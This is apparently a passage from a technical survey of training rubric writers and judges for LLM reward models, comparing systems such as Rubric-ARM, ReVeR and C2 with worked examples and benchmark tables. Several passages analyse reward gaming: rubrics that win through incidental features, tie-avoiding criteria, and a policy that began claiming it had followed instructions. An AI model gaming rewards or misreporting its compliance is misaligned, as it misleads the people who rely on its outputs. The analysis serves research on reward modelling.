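RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM write their own criteria, but their reward depends only on the verdict, so it trains the criteria indirectly. Other teams directly train a separate model, the rubric writer, to produce the criteria. This is difficult because preference datasets contain no rubrics. In the landlord's notice example, the annotator who preferred reply B left a label and perhaps a short critique, but no list of criteria.

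The usual solution is to reward a rubric for its effect on a judge. The writer produces a rubric, a judge applies it to both replies, and the writer earns 1 if the judge picks the reply that people preferred and 0 otherwise. This is the preference-consistency reward. Suppose the writer samples four rubrics for the notice:

| Rubric | Judge picks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the date; stays under 60 words; mentions storing water | B | 1 |
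| Uses plain prose; has no bullet points; has no greeting | B | 1 |
| Is accurate and helpful | B | 1 |
| Has a friendly tone; is easy to scan | A | 0 |

GRPO gives the first three rubrics an advantage of +0.58 and the last one −1.73. Only the first identifies the fault in reply A. The second describes incidental features of reply B and would lead the judge to reject a good summary in bullet points. The third adds almost nothing, but the judge also receives the prompt and can detect the missing date without the rubric's help. Every criterion in a winning rubric gets the same credit, including those that made no difference to the verdict.

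### Starting from imitation

Before reinforcement learning, teams usually fine-tune the writer on rubrics from a stronger model. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-Mini as the stronger model and gives it a prompt with the preferred and the rejected answer. GPT-4.1-Mini lists the prompt's explicit requirements as "hard rules" and turns each concrete difference between the answers into a general "principle". For the notice, the date and the word limit would be hard rules. The thanks at the end of reply A might lead to the principle that a summary should leave out unnecessary material.

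A model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the team discards the example if the verdict contradicts the label. This filter applies the same test as the preference-consistency reward, so it also lets through rubrics that describe accidental features.

The team fine-tuned one Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM, which averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, compared with 57.7% for Qwen3-8B doing both jobs without this fine-tuning. The gain comes from training both models, so it does not show how much the contrast between answers contributed. *OpenRubrics* also warns that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

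In this method, the teacher's input includes which answer won, but the writer it trains receives only the prompt. The writer can copy the hard rules because they follow from the prompt, but it can only learn which principles tend to accompany which kinds of prompt.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that rubrics written in one step contain too many criteria. Most examples in the data they examined had at least seven, and deleting a few at random before training a judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, first profiles each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt. It must support each observation with a quotation from the prompt and one from the answer. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two profiles, and this rubric must pass the same consistency filter.

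The profiling step has good experimental support. With an untuned Qwen3-8B as the judge, CDRRM's rubrics gave an average accuracy of 85.8% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 79.0% for rubrics from a writer trained without profiles and 76.4% for judging without a rubric. Training the writer on 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6%, and using 12,000 raised it only to 86.0%.

However, CDRRM's rubric writer reads both answers before it writes, even at test time. It can therefore decide which answer is better and then write criteria that favour it, in which case the rubric only restates that decision. This makes it hard to compare CDRRM's accuracy with that of a writer that sees only the prompt. A rubric fitted to one pair is also harder to reuse than one based on the prompt alone, which can be applied to every answer to that prompt.

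### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and the judge together

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both models with reinforcement learning. Their system, Rubric-ARM, treats the rubric as a latent action. It is an action because the writer chooses it and receives a reward for the choice, and latent because the data never show what the right choice was. The two models share one objective:

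maximise E[ 1(v = v\*) ], where R ~ W(x) and (c, v) ~ J(x, A, B, R)

The writer W reads the prompt x and samples a rubric R. The judge J reads the prompt, both answers and the rubric, and produces a critique c and a verdict v. The term 1(v = v\*) is the usual outcome reward, where v\* is the human label.

In practice, the two models receive slightly different rewards:

- Judge: 1(v = v\*) + a format reward
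- Writer: 1(v = v\*)

The judge earns the format reward by explaining its assessment of every criterion, giving an overall justification and ending with a decision. This encourages the judge to go through the rubric, but it can earn the reward even if its explanations are false. The writer's reward comes from a single judgment per rubric. The judge always picks its most likely next word, so the same rubric always leads to the same verdict.

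After a supervised warm-up on open datasets, Xu and colleagues alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer. They keep the writer fixed while training the judge, reusing one stored rubric per prompt. When they train the writer, they keep the judge fixed and sample six rubrics per prompt. The team ran three rounds, each on a separate part of the data. Training both models at once would keep changing each one's target, because a change in the judge alone might turn a rubric's reward from 1 to 0. Xu and colleagues compare this to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model that depends on them.

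Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten test sets where Rubric-RM had scored 70.1%, and 76.2% when its answer was decided by a vote over five judgments. Even without voting, it scored slightly higher than the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which scored 74.0%, although each of Rubric-ARM's two models has only 8 billion parameters. Swapping the order of the answers changed Rubric-ARM's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on the general Qwen model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to shuffling the answers during training.

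In one Rubric-ARM example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. One answer discusses armed conflict, and the other calls thumb wars a harmless pastime. A competing judge chooses the first answer, which is longer. Rubric-ARM's rubric has a first hard rule that the answer must say whether a thumb war is violence, and its judge correctly chooses the second.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of training the writer. Rubric-RM differs from Rubric-ARM in both the writer and the judge, and neither of the reported ablations keeps the writer fixed throughout. Some or most of the 4.7-point gain could come from the judge.

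### Why the judge goes first

Each round trains the judge first because, intuitively, an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer misleading rewards. If the judge overlooks the missing date even when the rubric requires one, the best rubric for the notice earns 0.

Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about variance, the amount of random noise in a training step. Let p be the probability that the judge is right given a certain rubric. Let u_J and u_W be the directions in which a step would move the judge and the writer to make their outputs more likely. The variances of the two steps are then:

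- Judge, with the rubric fixed: p(1 − p) · ‖u_J‖²
- Writer, with the judge fixed: E[ p(1 − p) · ‖u_W‖² ] + Var( p · u_W )

The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the verdict is. It equals 0.24 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The writer's step has an additional source of noise, because its direction varies with the rubric. The judge's step doesn't have this noise because its rubric stays the same.

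The theorem states that the writer's step is noisier than the judge's whenever

‖u_W‖ / ‖u_J‖ > √( (1 − p) / (1 − p + C·p) )

where C, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the pull varies between rubrics. If p is 0.75 and C is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.63, so the result holds even if the writer's gradient is a third shorter than the judge's. Xu and colleagues assume that this condition holds early in training, on the grounds that the two models write texts of similar length.

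The theorem gives only weak support for the training schedule. It ranks two updates by noise, but does not show that starting with the less noisy one leads to a better final model, or that alternating training is better than simultaneous training. The derivation uses raw rewards and a judge that samples its verdicts, whereas the training uses GRPO's group-relative advantages and, when training the writer, a judge whose verdict is fixed once the rubric is given.

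The experiment gives more direct evidence. Starting each round with the writer lowered the average from 74.8% to 72.4%, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6%. Most of both drops comes from one of the ten test sets, the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4% and 25.6%, respectively. Over the other nine, the averages are 78.4% for the full method, 77.6% with the writer first and 77.8% without the format reward. With voting over five judgments, the precise-instruction scores rise to 39.4% and 43.8%, compared with 46.2% for the full method. The original order and the format reward both seem to help, mainly by making single judgments of precise instructions more reliable.

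### ReVeR: rubrics from the prompt alone

Rubric-ARM's writer is not given the answers, but it is first trained to imitate rubrics that were written with access to them. Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that this biases the writer. A teacher that compares two answers focuses on their differences, and may leave out a requirement that both meet or both miss. If replies A and B had both given the date, the teacher would have no reason to mention it, although a third summary might omit it.

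In their system, ReVeR, the teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also sees only the prompt when it writes the rubric. It first reasons about what the user wants and how an answer could fail. It then judges the two answers in separate sessions, without knowing which one people preferred. Liu and Wang use the preference label only afterwards, to keep the examples in which the preferred answer scored higher. Of 41,388 examples, 73% passed. Two 4-billion-parameter models, a writer and a judge, then learned to imitate the results.

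The judge scores one answer at a time. Each hard rule gets 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program combines them:

score = (sum of hard-rule scores) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so good style can never make up for a broken hard rule. Suppose the rubric for the notice has two hard rules (gives the date, stays under 60 words) and one principle (is useful to tenants). If reply A meets one hard rule and gets 80 on the principle, it scores 1.79. Reply B meets both hard rules, so it scores higher, at 2.59, even with only 60 on the principle.

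The judge can also run short Python programs, for example to count words. In one test case, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. The better answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote this requirement into their rubrics, but their judges checked it differently. ReVeR's judge counted with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge relied on reading and chose the wrong answer in all three runs, whichever answer came first.

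After the imitation stage, Liu and Wang trained the writer with GRPO and kept the judge fixed. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if it is well formed and the preferred answer scores higher. Ties and reversed preferences get no reward.

### What reinforcement learning did to the rubrics

Liu and Wang measured the writer's ability to tell two answers apart separately from its fidelity to the task. For fidelity, they used RubricBench, where experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without looking at any answers. A model checked which generated criteria matched an expert criterion in meaning. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the writer covered, precision is the share of its own criteria that matched an expert criterion, and F1 combines the two. The table also gives the average score of policies trained with each reward model, using either DPO or GRPO. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

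| Reward model | F1, chat | F1, instructions | Preference accuracy | Policy, DPO | Policy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 22.8 | 32.2 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 34.9 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 32.1 | 46.3 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, with reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised ReVeR's preference accuracy by one point but lowered its agreement with the experts by much more, five points on chat and eight on instruction following. The accuracy gain shrinks to 0.3 points when the judge scores each answer five times, and Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so the gain may be due to chance. Training the rubric writer with reinforcement learning made policies trained with GRPO slightly better and those trained with DPO slightly worse.

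The rule about ties explains much of the change. Two answers often satisfy the same hard rules but seldom get the same score out of 100 on a principle, so a writer can avoid ties by writing more principles. On chat prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 48% to 38% and ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9%. On instruction prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53% and ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4%.

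The new principles did not make the verdicts much better. On RubricBench, when principles decided the outcome, the reinforcement-trained version was right 49.5% of the time on chat and 46.5% on instruction following, which is close to chance. When hard rules decided, it was right 58.5% and 77.1% of the time. Principles did somewhat better across the wider range of tests, where they favoured the preferred answer in 58% to 59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules. A tie earns 0 and a random guess earns 0.5 on average, so the reward favours breaking ties even at random. Giving half a point for a tie would remove that incentive.

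The criteria that the writer dropped after reinforcement learning were often the most specific ones, such as writing entirely in Spanish or putting exactly six asterisks before the summary. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. For the notice, this would be like replacing "gives the date of the shut-off" with "conveys the key information accurately".

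Wording may explain part of the measured loss. The trained writer adds more examples in parentheses, and hard rules with these examples matched an expert criterion 37.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for those without. But wording can't explain the shift from hard rules to principles, which doesn't depend on the matching model.

Lower fidelity hurt accuracy mainly on instruction prompts. There, the trained version was right 37% of the time when its rubric covered no expert criterion and 72% when it covered three. On chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria the rubric covered. Expert criteria for chat may have less to do with which answer people prefer.

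Rubric-ARM used nearly the same reward for its writer without a similar loss. Its F1 is slightly higher and its recall lower than those of Rubric-RM, which had only supervised training. One plausible reason is that Rubric-ARM's judge must always name a winner, so avoiding ties does not raise the writer's reward, but the two systems also differ in their data and starting models.

Rubric-ARM did worse as a reward for training policies. Xu and colleagues reported that GRPO with their reward model raised a policy's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 72.5% to 76.2% under strict grading. Liu and Wang trained the same policy model on a different mix of prompts, and its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.4% as its answers began to include claims that it had followed the instructions.

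### Checking the rubric with a second judge

When one model writes the rubric and the verdict in a single output, the rubric may have no influence on the verdict at all. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, add a reward that depends on whether the rubric helps another model. Their judge, Proxy-GRM, compares answers to questions about images. It reads both answers and then writes a rubric, an evaluation and a verdict. A second model, the proxy, receives the rubric but not the evaluation or the verdict, and has to pick the better answer. The reward has three terms:

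r = r_verdict + r_proxy + 0.5 · r_format

The first two terms are 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and the third is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. If a judge of the notice wrote a rubric about friendly tone but chose B, the proxy might follow the rubric and choose A. The judge would then earn 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. With a rubric that required the date, it would earn 2.5.

The proxy reads the question, the image and both answers as well as the rubric, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as using only the rubric as evidence. It needs the answers to apply the rubric, but a capable proxy can also find the better answer without the rubric. In that case, the judge earns the reward even if its rubric is empty.

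Results with different proxies fit this concern. A proxy that had learned to apply rubrics by imitation led to a judge with 75.2% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images. When the team trained the same proxy further with a reward for correct verdicts, the resulting judge scored only 73.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on the verdict makes a proxy's evaluations less consistent with its choices. Such a proxy may also depend less on the rubric, which would make its verdict a poorer measure of the rubric's quality. Using a weak proxy, an untrained model with 3 billion parameters, led to the lowest average score of the eight proxies the team tried.

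Without a proxy, the judge scored 72.2% on VL-RewardBench, so the best proxy added three points, or about 38 of the 1,247 pairs. It added 0.3 points on one of the other two test sets and nothing on the other. The team tried seven schemes in which the proxy's result changed the size of the reward for the verdict, and adding the proxy's result to the verdict reward worked best.

Stronger evidence comes from giving the finished rubrics to three other judges. On each of three test sets, all three judges were more accurate with rubrics from the proxy-trained model than with rubrics from the same model trained without a proxy, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. The ordinary verdict reward produced a larger gain, however. One judge scored 36.9% on VL-RewardBench with rubrics from an untrained model of the same size, 52.3% with rubrics from the model trained without a proxy, and 54.1% with rubrics from the proxy-trained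 model.

### Rubrics that describe accidents

None of these rewards rules out the rubric that requires plain prose without bullet points or a greeting. That rubric favors reply B, so it passes the consistency filter and receives the full reward from a judge. It also works with any second judge that follows it, because a missing greeting is easy to check. A rubric that works with other judges contains usable information about the preferred answer, but it may not give the reason for the preference.

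An example from *CDRRM* shows how a sound criterion and an accidental one can come from the same pair of answers. A user asks for an executive summary of a company. The preferred answer is one compact paragraph, while the rejected one has headings and lists and breaks off mid-sentence. Given both answers, the rubric-writing model produced two hard rules. One requires a complete summary, which any reader would want. The other forbids headings and bullet points that the user did not ask for, which would count against many good executive summaries.

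Hiding the answers from the writer prevents this kind of tailoring. In the notice example, the writer does not see that reply A opens with a greeting, so it can't ban greetings to defeat that reply. It can still learn shortcuts that hold across many pairs, such as criteria that favour longer answers. ReVeR's drift towards general qualities shows that a writer can drop specific requirements under this reward even without seeing the answers.

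Hiding the answers from the teacher as well should remove more of the bias. ReVeR's imitation-only version agrees with the expert rubrics far better than Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM do, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answers, because ReVeR also had a different teacher, a newer base model and training on the teacher's reasoning. The experts also worked from the prompt alone, as ReVeR's writer does, so their rubrics naturally resemble ReVeR's more than those of a system that learned from comparisons.

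A rubric writer that sees only the prompt can still misread it. One user asked what the savings would be for "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The first rule in Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user had not mentioned an annual amount. Its judge then preferred an answer with an invented interest rate and a wrong total over one that asked for the missing details.

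RM-Bench gives more direct evidence about the effect of incidental style, since it includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive. CDRRM's profiling raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 75.0% to 86.1%, a larger gain than on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.4%. Requiring quotations as evidence seems to help against misleading style, even though the rubric writer sees both answers. On the chat part of RM-Bench, Rubric-ARM scored 69.2% and Rubric-RM 65.7%, while reinforcement learning on ReVeR's writer barely changed accuracy, from 65.9% to 65.4%.

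## Training a judge to apply a rubric or reject it

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) describes a judge comparing two programs that should each return a list of n numbers. One program had an infinite loop, and the rubric included a check for that fault. The judge explained the fault correctly but attributed it to the wrong program and chose the broken one.

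Choosing criteria and applying them are separate skills. For the landlord's notice, choosing means deciding that a summary must give the date, and applying means noticing that reply A leaves it out. A preference label doesn't show which skill failed, because a wrong verdict may come from a bad criterion or from a mistake in checking a good one. Rubric-ARM rewarded its judge for explaining each criterion, but not for scoring it correctly. Scoring can be rewarded separately if each criterion has its own label.

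### A reward for every criterion

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from a team at Huawei, trains a judge this way for questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. Another model writes the rubrics beforehand, with about three criteria per question, and the judge only applies them.

Each label is the median grade from several frontier models, which act as teachers. If five teachers gave reply B grades of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for telling tenants to store water, the label would be 1, and the 0 from the teacher that missed the sentence would not change it.

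About 61% of the criteria concern something a program can check, such as a number, a time or a position in the image. For these, the judge copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a program, not the judge, checks it against a stored target. For the notice, the target would be "14 May". The judge would extract "14 May" from reply B and find nothing to extract from reply A. The program also recognises equivalent values, so 2/3 matches a target of 4/6. For the remaining criteria, the judge reads a reference text and gives a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1.

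The team hides the stored target from the judge, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. It also hides the image, because a judge that saw the chart might solve the problem itself and credit an answer that never states the solution.

During reinforcement learning, the judge earns two rewards:

- Format: 1 if the output is valid JSON (a structured text format) and every field has the right type, otherwise 0
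- Content: (1/K) Σₖ mₖ, where K is the number of criteria and mₖ is 1 if the k-th extracted value or credit is correct and 0 if it is not

A judge is less likely to get this reward by luck than a reward for the verdict, since random guesses on four yes-or-no criteria have only a 1 in 16 chance of all being correct.

The judge also writes a sentence or two of reasons for each criterion, but the team left this reasoning unsupervised so that a program could compute the whole reward. A judge could give reply A no credit for tone because it misread a sentence, and still earn full marks if the teachers gave no credit for a different reason. Labels for each criterion limit such errors to a narrower question but don't rule them out.

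### What the training added

The team tested three versions of the judge on 1,000 answers with 3,148 criteria in total. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of answers for which the judge got every criterion right.

| Judge | Right kind of check | Extracted values | Credits | All criteria | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.0 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
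| Imitation of the teachers | 100.0 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Imitation alone can produce most of the improvement. Much of the improvement is in following instructions, since the untrained judge often graded a criterion itself when it should have extracted a value, or called the wrong program. Reinforcement learning beat imitation by 0.7 points, or about 22 criteria, mostly among those that need judgment. The team suggests that reinforcement learning taught the judge to reason about the rubric instead of mimicking the teachers. A difference of 22 criteria is weak evidence for that, especially since the reward did not depend on the reasoning and the labels came from the teachers.

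A second test used 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and others, the adversarial ones, hid the lack of an answer behind technical jargon or a complicated formula. With all the safeguards in place, the judge gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of the first kind and 18.0% of the second. Removing the checking program and letting the judge grade everything raised these rates to 15.1% and 21.2%, even though accuracy on ordinary answers rose slightly, to 95.3%. Showing the judge the stored targets raised the rates to 15.7% and 22.4%.

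The way the team combines the scores makes such errors matter more. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets 0 overall. If the date were essential, reply A would get 0 instead of the 4 points it earned from the weighted sum in the first section. This stops good style from making up for a missing date, but it also means that a single mistake by the judge can reduce a good answer's reward to 0.

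The team then used the judge to train a policy on three datasets. The policy's average score across 15 visual test sets was between 77.7% and 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies rewarded only for the final answer and 73.5% before training. The rubrics, the way of combining scores and the judge all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's training contributed.

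### When the rubric itself is wrong

A judge trained only to apply criteria will also apply bad ones. If a rubric asks for a friendly tone and text that is easy to scan, the judge should correctly report that reply A does better on both.

Kawabata and Sugawara measured the damage on the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. They first trained judges on 5,000 preference pairs with an ordinary verdict reward. The untrained models then wrote five rubrics for each test pair, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics from 1 to 5. On 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2), the judges' accuracy was:

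| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |

A randomly chosen rubric made little difference on average because good and bad rubrics had large effects that roughly cancelled out. The other columns show these effects, so the judges were not ignoring the rubrics.

The size of the gap should be interpreted with care, though. GPT-5's instructions reserved the lowest grade for rubrics that would lead to a wrong judgment, so grade and accuracy were partly linked by design. The rubric writer also reads both answers, and the judge receives the writer's analysis along with the checklist. In one published example, about a recipe for soap bubbles, the analysis included an explicit statement that assistant B is better. The difference between a "good" and a "bad" rubric can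 therefore be whether the writer picked the better answer.

### Labelling rubrics by their effect

C2 turns this weakness into training data without any human or teacher labels for the rubrics. The untrained model first judges the pair without a rubric. If l is the answer people preferred, l̄ the other answer and c the prompt with both answers, the margin is

m₀ = log p(l | c) − log p(l̄ | c)

A positive margin means that the model favours the right answer. The same model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each one. For a rubric r, the new margin is

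m(r) = log p(l | c, r) − log p(l̄ | c, r)

The rubric counts as helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀), meaning that it leads to the right verdict and improves on judging without a rubric. It counts as misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀), meaning that it leads to the wrong verdict and the result is worse than judging without a rubric.

Suppose that, without a rubric, the model gives reply B a 40% chance of being better. The margin is log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so a helpful rubric needs a margin above 0 and a misleading one a margin below −0.41. Four rubrics might have these effects:

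| Rubric | Chance given to B | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date of the shut-off | 80% | 1.39 | Helpful |
| Uses plain prose; has no bullet points or greeting | 90% | 2.20 | Helpful |
| Is accurate and helpful | 45% | −0.20 | Neither |
| Has a friendly tone; is easy to scan | 25% | −1.10 | Misleading |

The third rubric moves the model in the right direction, but not enough to change its verdict. C2 keeps only the helpful rubric with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest. Here, it would keep the rubric that bans greetings and discard the one that requires the date. The margin measures how strongly a rubric pushes the model towards the label, but not whether the reason is sound.

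Kawabata and Sugawara sampled again up to five times if the 16 rubrics did not include both a helpful one, which led the untrained model to the right answer, and a misleading one, which led it to the wrong answer. They found both kinds for 93% of the 5,000 training pairs with Qwen3 and for 98% with Tulu3.

### Teaching the judge to say no

The writer learns from these pairs of rubrics through DPO, which makes the helpful rubric more likely relative to the misleading one. The judge learns through GRPO on three versions of each preference pair, one without a rubric, one with the helpful rubric and one with the misleading rubric. When it has a rubric, the judge must first call it "helpful" or "misleading" and then give its verdict. The reward is

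r = 0.6 · r_verdict + 0.3 · r_rubric + 0.1 · r_format

where each term is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose the judge receives the rubric about friendly tone. If it calls the rubric misleading and picks B, it earns 1. If it trusts the rubric but still picks B, it earns 0.4. If it rejects the rubric and picks A, it earns −0.2.

After training, the system writes a rubric for each new pair. If the judge calls the rubric helpful, the system keeps the judge's verdict. If not, the system discards that verdict and has the judge decide again without a rubric.

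A judge could earn the rubric reward without considering whether the criteria suit the prompt. Every misleading rubric in the training data pushed the untrained model towards the wrong answer, so the judge could pick a winner first and then call the rubric misleading whenever it seemed to favour the other answer. It would earn the full rubric reward on every pair it got right.

Results with different mixtures of rubrics suggest that the trained judge uses the rubrics. On the 300 hard pairs, Kawabata and Sugawara varied the share of good rubrics from 90% to 10%. The label-only Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. Even with 90% bad rubrics, C2 scored well above the label-only judge's 61.0% without any rubric. Rejecting bad rubrics can't alone explain that, so the training seems to have made the judge better at comparing answers in general. The weaker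 Tulu3 judge was less reliable. With 90% good rubrics, it did slightly worse than its label-only counterpart (51% against 53%), apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics.

### C2 against labels alone and against a larger writer

The main comparison uses RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The label-only judge had the same preference pairs and roughly the same amount of training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

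| System | Qwen3, RM-Bench | Qwen3, average | Tulu3, RM-Bench | Tulu3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.1 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| Label-only judge | 81.3 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 55.0 |
| Label-only judge with its own rubrics | 81.3 | 75.6 | 64.2 | 52.8 |
| Label-only judge with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 84.6 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 58.3 |

With Qwen3, C2 matched the judge that used rubrics from a model four times larger. Its largest gain over the label-only judge, 6.5 points, was on RM-Bench. C2 generates about 2.4 times as much text per verdict, but on RewardBench it still scored about two points higher than a label-only judge that used equal computation for majority voting.

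The Tulu3 results are much less favourable. C2 gained 3.3 points over the label-only judge, while using rubrics from Qwen3-32B gained 15.4. The larger model's input includes both answers, so its rubrics may convey its verdict on them as well as better criteria. In either case, the weaker model could not learn from preference labels everything that the larger model's rubrics provided.

Misleading rubrics were important as negative examples. When Kawabata and Sugawara trained both models only on helpful rubrics, average accuracy on the first three test sets fell from 83.5% to 80.7% for Qwen3 and from 64.5% to 60.9% for Tulu3. Tulu3 then did slightly worse than its label-only judge, which uses no rubrics and averages 61.4% on the same tests. This ablation also trained the writer by imitation instead of DPO and gave the judge less data, so the missing negative examples may not account for the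 whole drop. Replacing only the judge with the label-only version lowered Qwen3's average by 2.3 points, and leaving the writer untrained lowered it by 1.5.

C2 also reports a blind inspection of 80 rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 writer and 80 from the trained one. The share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that relied only on vague questions fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. ReVeR's writer, by contrast, produced more general criteria under reinforcement learning. C2's writer is given the answers, so it can ask about specific differences between them. But the share of rubrics with requirements that went beyond the prompt, such as a ban on greetings, rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

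C2 also produced better policies than the label-only judge. Each judge ranked eight candidate answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a policy was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares answers with a correction for length, the Tulu3 policy's win rate rose from 12.8% to 19.0% with the label-only judge and to 25.0% with C2. The Qwen3 policy's win rate rose from 37.4% to 38.2% and 40.9%, respectively. C2 was also better at picking one answer out of 16, choosing correctly 47.5% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 44.4% for the label-only judge.

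### Criteria that depend on the user

Some tenants would prefer reply A's friendly layout if it had the date, so the right rubric can depend on the reader as well as the prompt. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to infer a user's criteria from three earlier choices. The judge describes the user, derives weighted criteria for the current question and then scores the answers. For one user who asked for music, it gave 30 points to helpfulness and 20 to factual accuracy. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it raised accuracy to 25 and added 15 for openness to different views.

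The judge first imitates evaluations by OpenAI's o3. In the reinforcement learning stage, its reward is

r = 0.5 · r_process + 1.0 · r_verdict

The verdict reward is 1 if the judge gives the higher score to the answer the user preferred. For the process reward, another model reads the judge's evaluation and rates from 0 to 1 how well it covers the user's stated preferences. The judge does not see those preferences and has to infer them from the user's earlier choices. If a user has stated none, a model infers them from the same choices. A right verdict gets 1.4 if the evaluation covers 80% of the preferences and 1 if it covers none, while a wrong verdict with full coverage gets 0.5.

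Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with different combinations of the two rewards. They tested it on personal choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from PRISM, a collection of conversations with users from many backgrounds.

| Training | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| With the process reward | 69.1 | 60.9 |
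| With the verdict reward | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| With both | 71.1 | 63.8 |

Rewarding coverage of the criteria improved the verdicts even without a reward for the verdict itself. When added to a verdict reward, however, the coverage reward raised scores by only about one point, less than the standard error on Chatbot Arena. A final training stage on difficult pairs, without the process reward, raised the scores to 72.7% and 65.3%.

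The judge needs several past choices from each user. On Chatbot Arena, a version trained with one choice per user scored 59.8%, compared with 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Averaging 16 evaluations for the user and adding eight based on similar users brought the score to 75.9%. Using only the eight similar users gave 66.9%, so other people's criteria work better alongside the user's own than in place of them. Training with P-GenRM as the reward raised an 8-billion-parameter policy from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale of personal fit, above an untuned 70-billion-parameter model at 3.16. Three language models gave those ratings.

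### Evidence under each criterion

The execution problem is easy to see in shopping because many claims about a product are either true or false. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a judge for shopping assistants at Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace. They converted a month of browsing and buying into conversations with pairs of replies. The preferred reply fits what the shopper did next, and the other usually has one deliberate flaw, such as a false product detail.

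The judge writes its own weighted criteria, scores both replies on each one and cites evidence from the conversation or the product data. After imitating evaluations by GPT-5.6 Sol, it goes through GRPO with the reward

r = r_verdict + 0.25 · (1/K) Σₖ (F_A,k + F_B,k) / 2

F_A,k is 1 if the evidence supports the judge's claims about reply A under criterion k, 0.5 if it supports them in part, and 0 if it does not support them. F_B,k is the same score for reply B. GPT-5.6 Sol also checks these claims, though a program can check numerical comparisons directly.

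Suppose a student wants a kettle for a dormitory, and the judge compares two kettles on price and power. The product data confirm both prices and the first kettle's power, but the judge cites a nonexistent review for the second kettle's power. Price earns 1 and power earns 0.5, for an average of 0.75, so the evidence term is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. If the judge replaced power with colour and described both colours correctly, it would earn the full 0.25, because the reward depends on whether claims are true, not on whether the criteria matter to the shopper.

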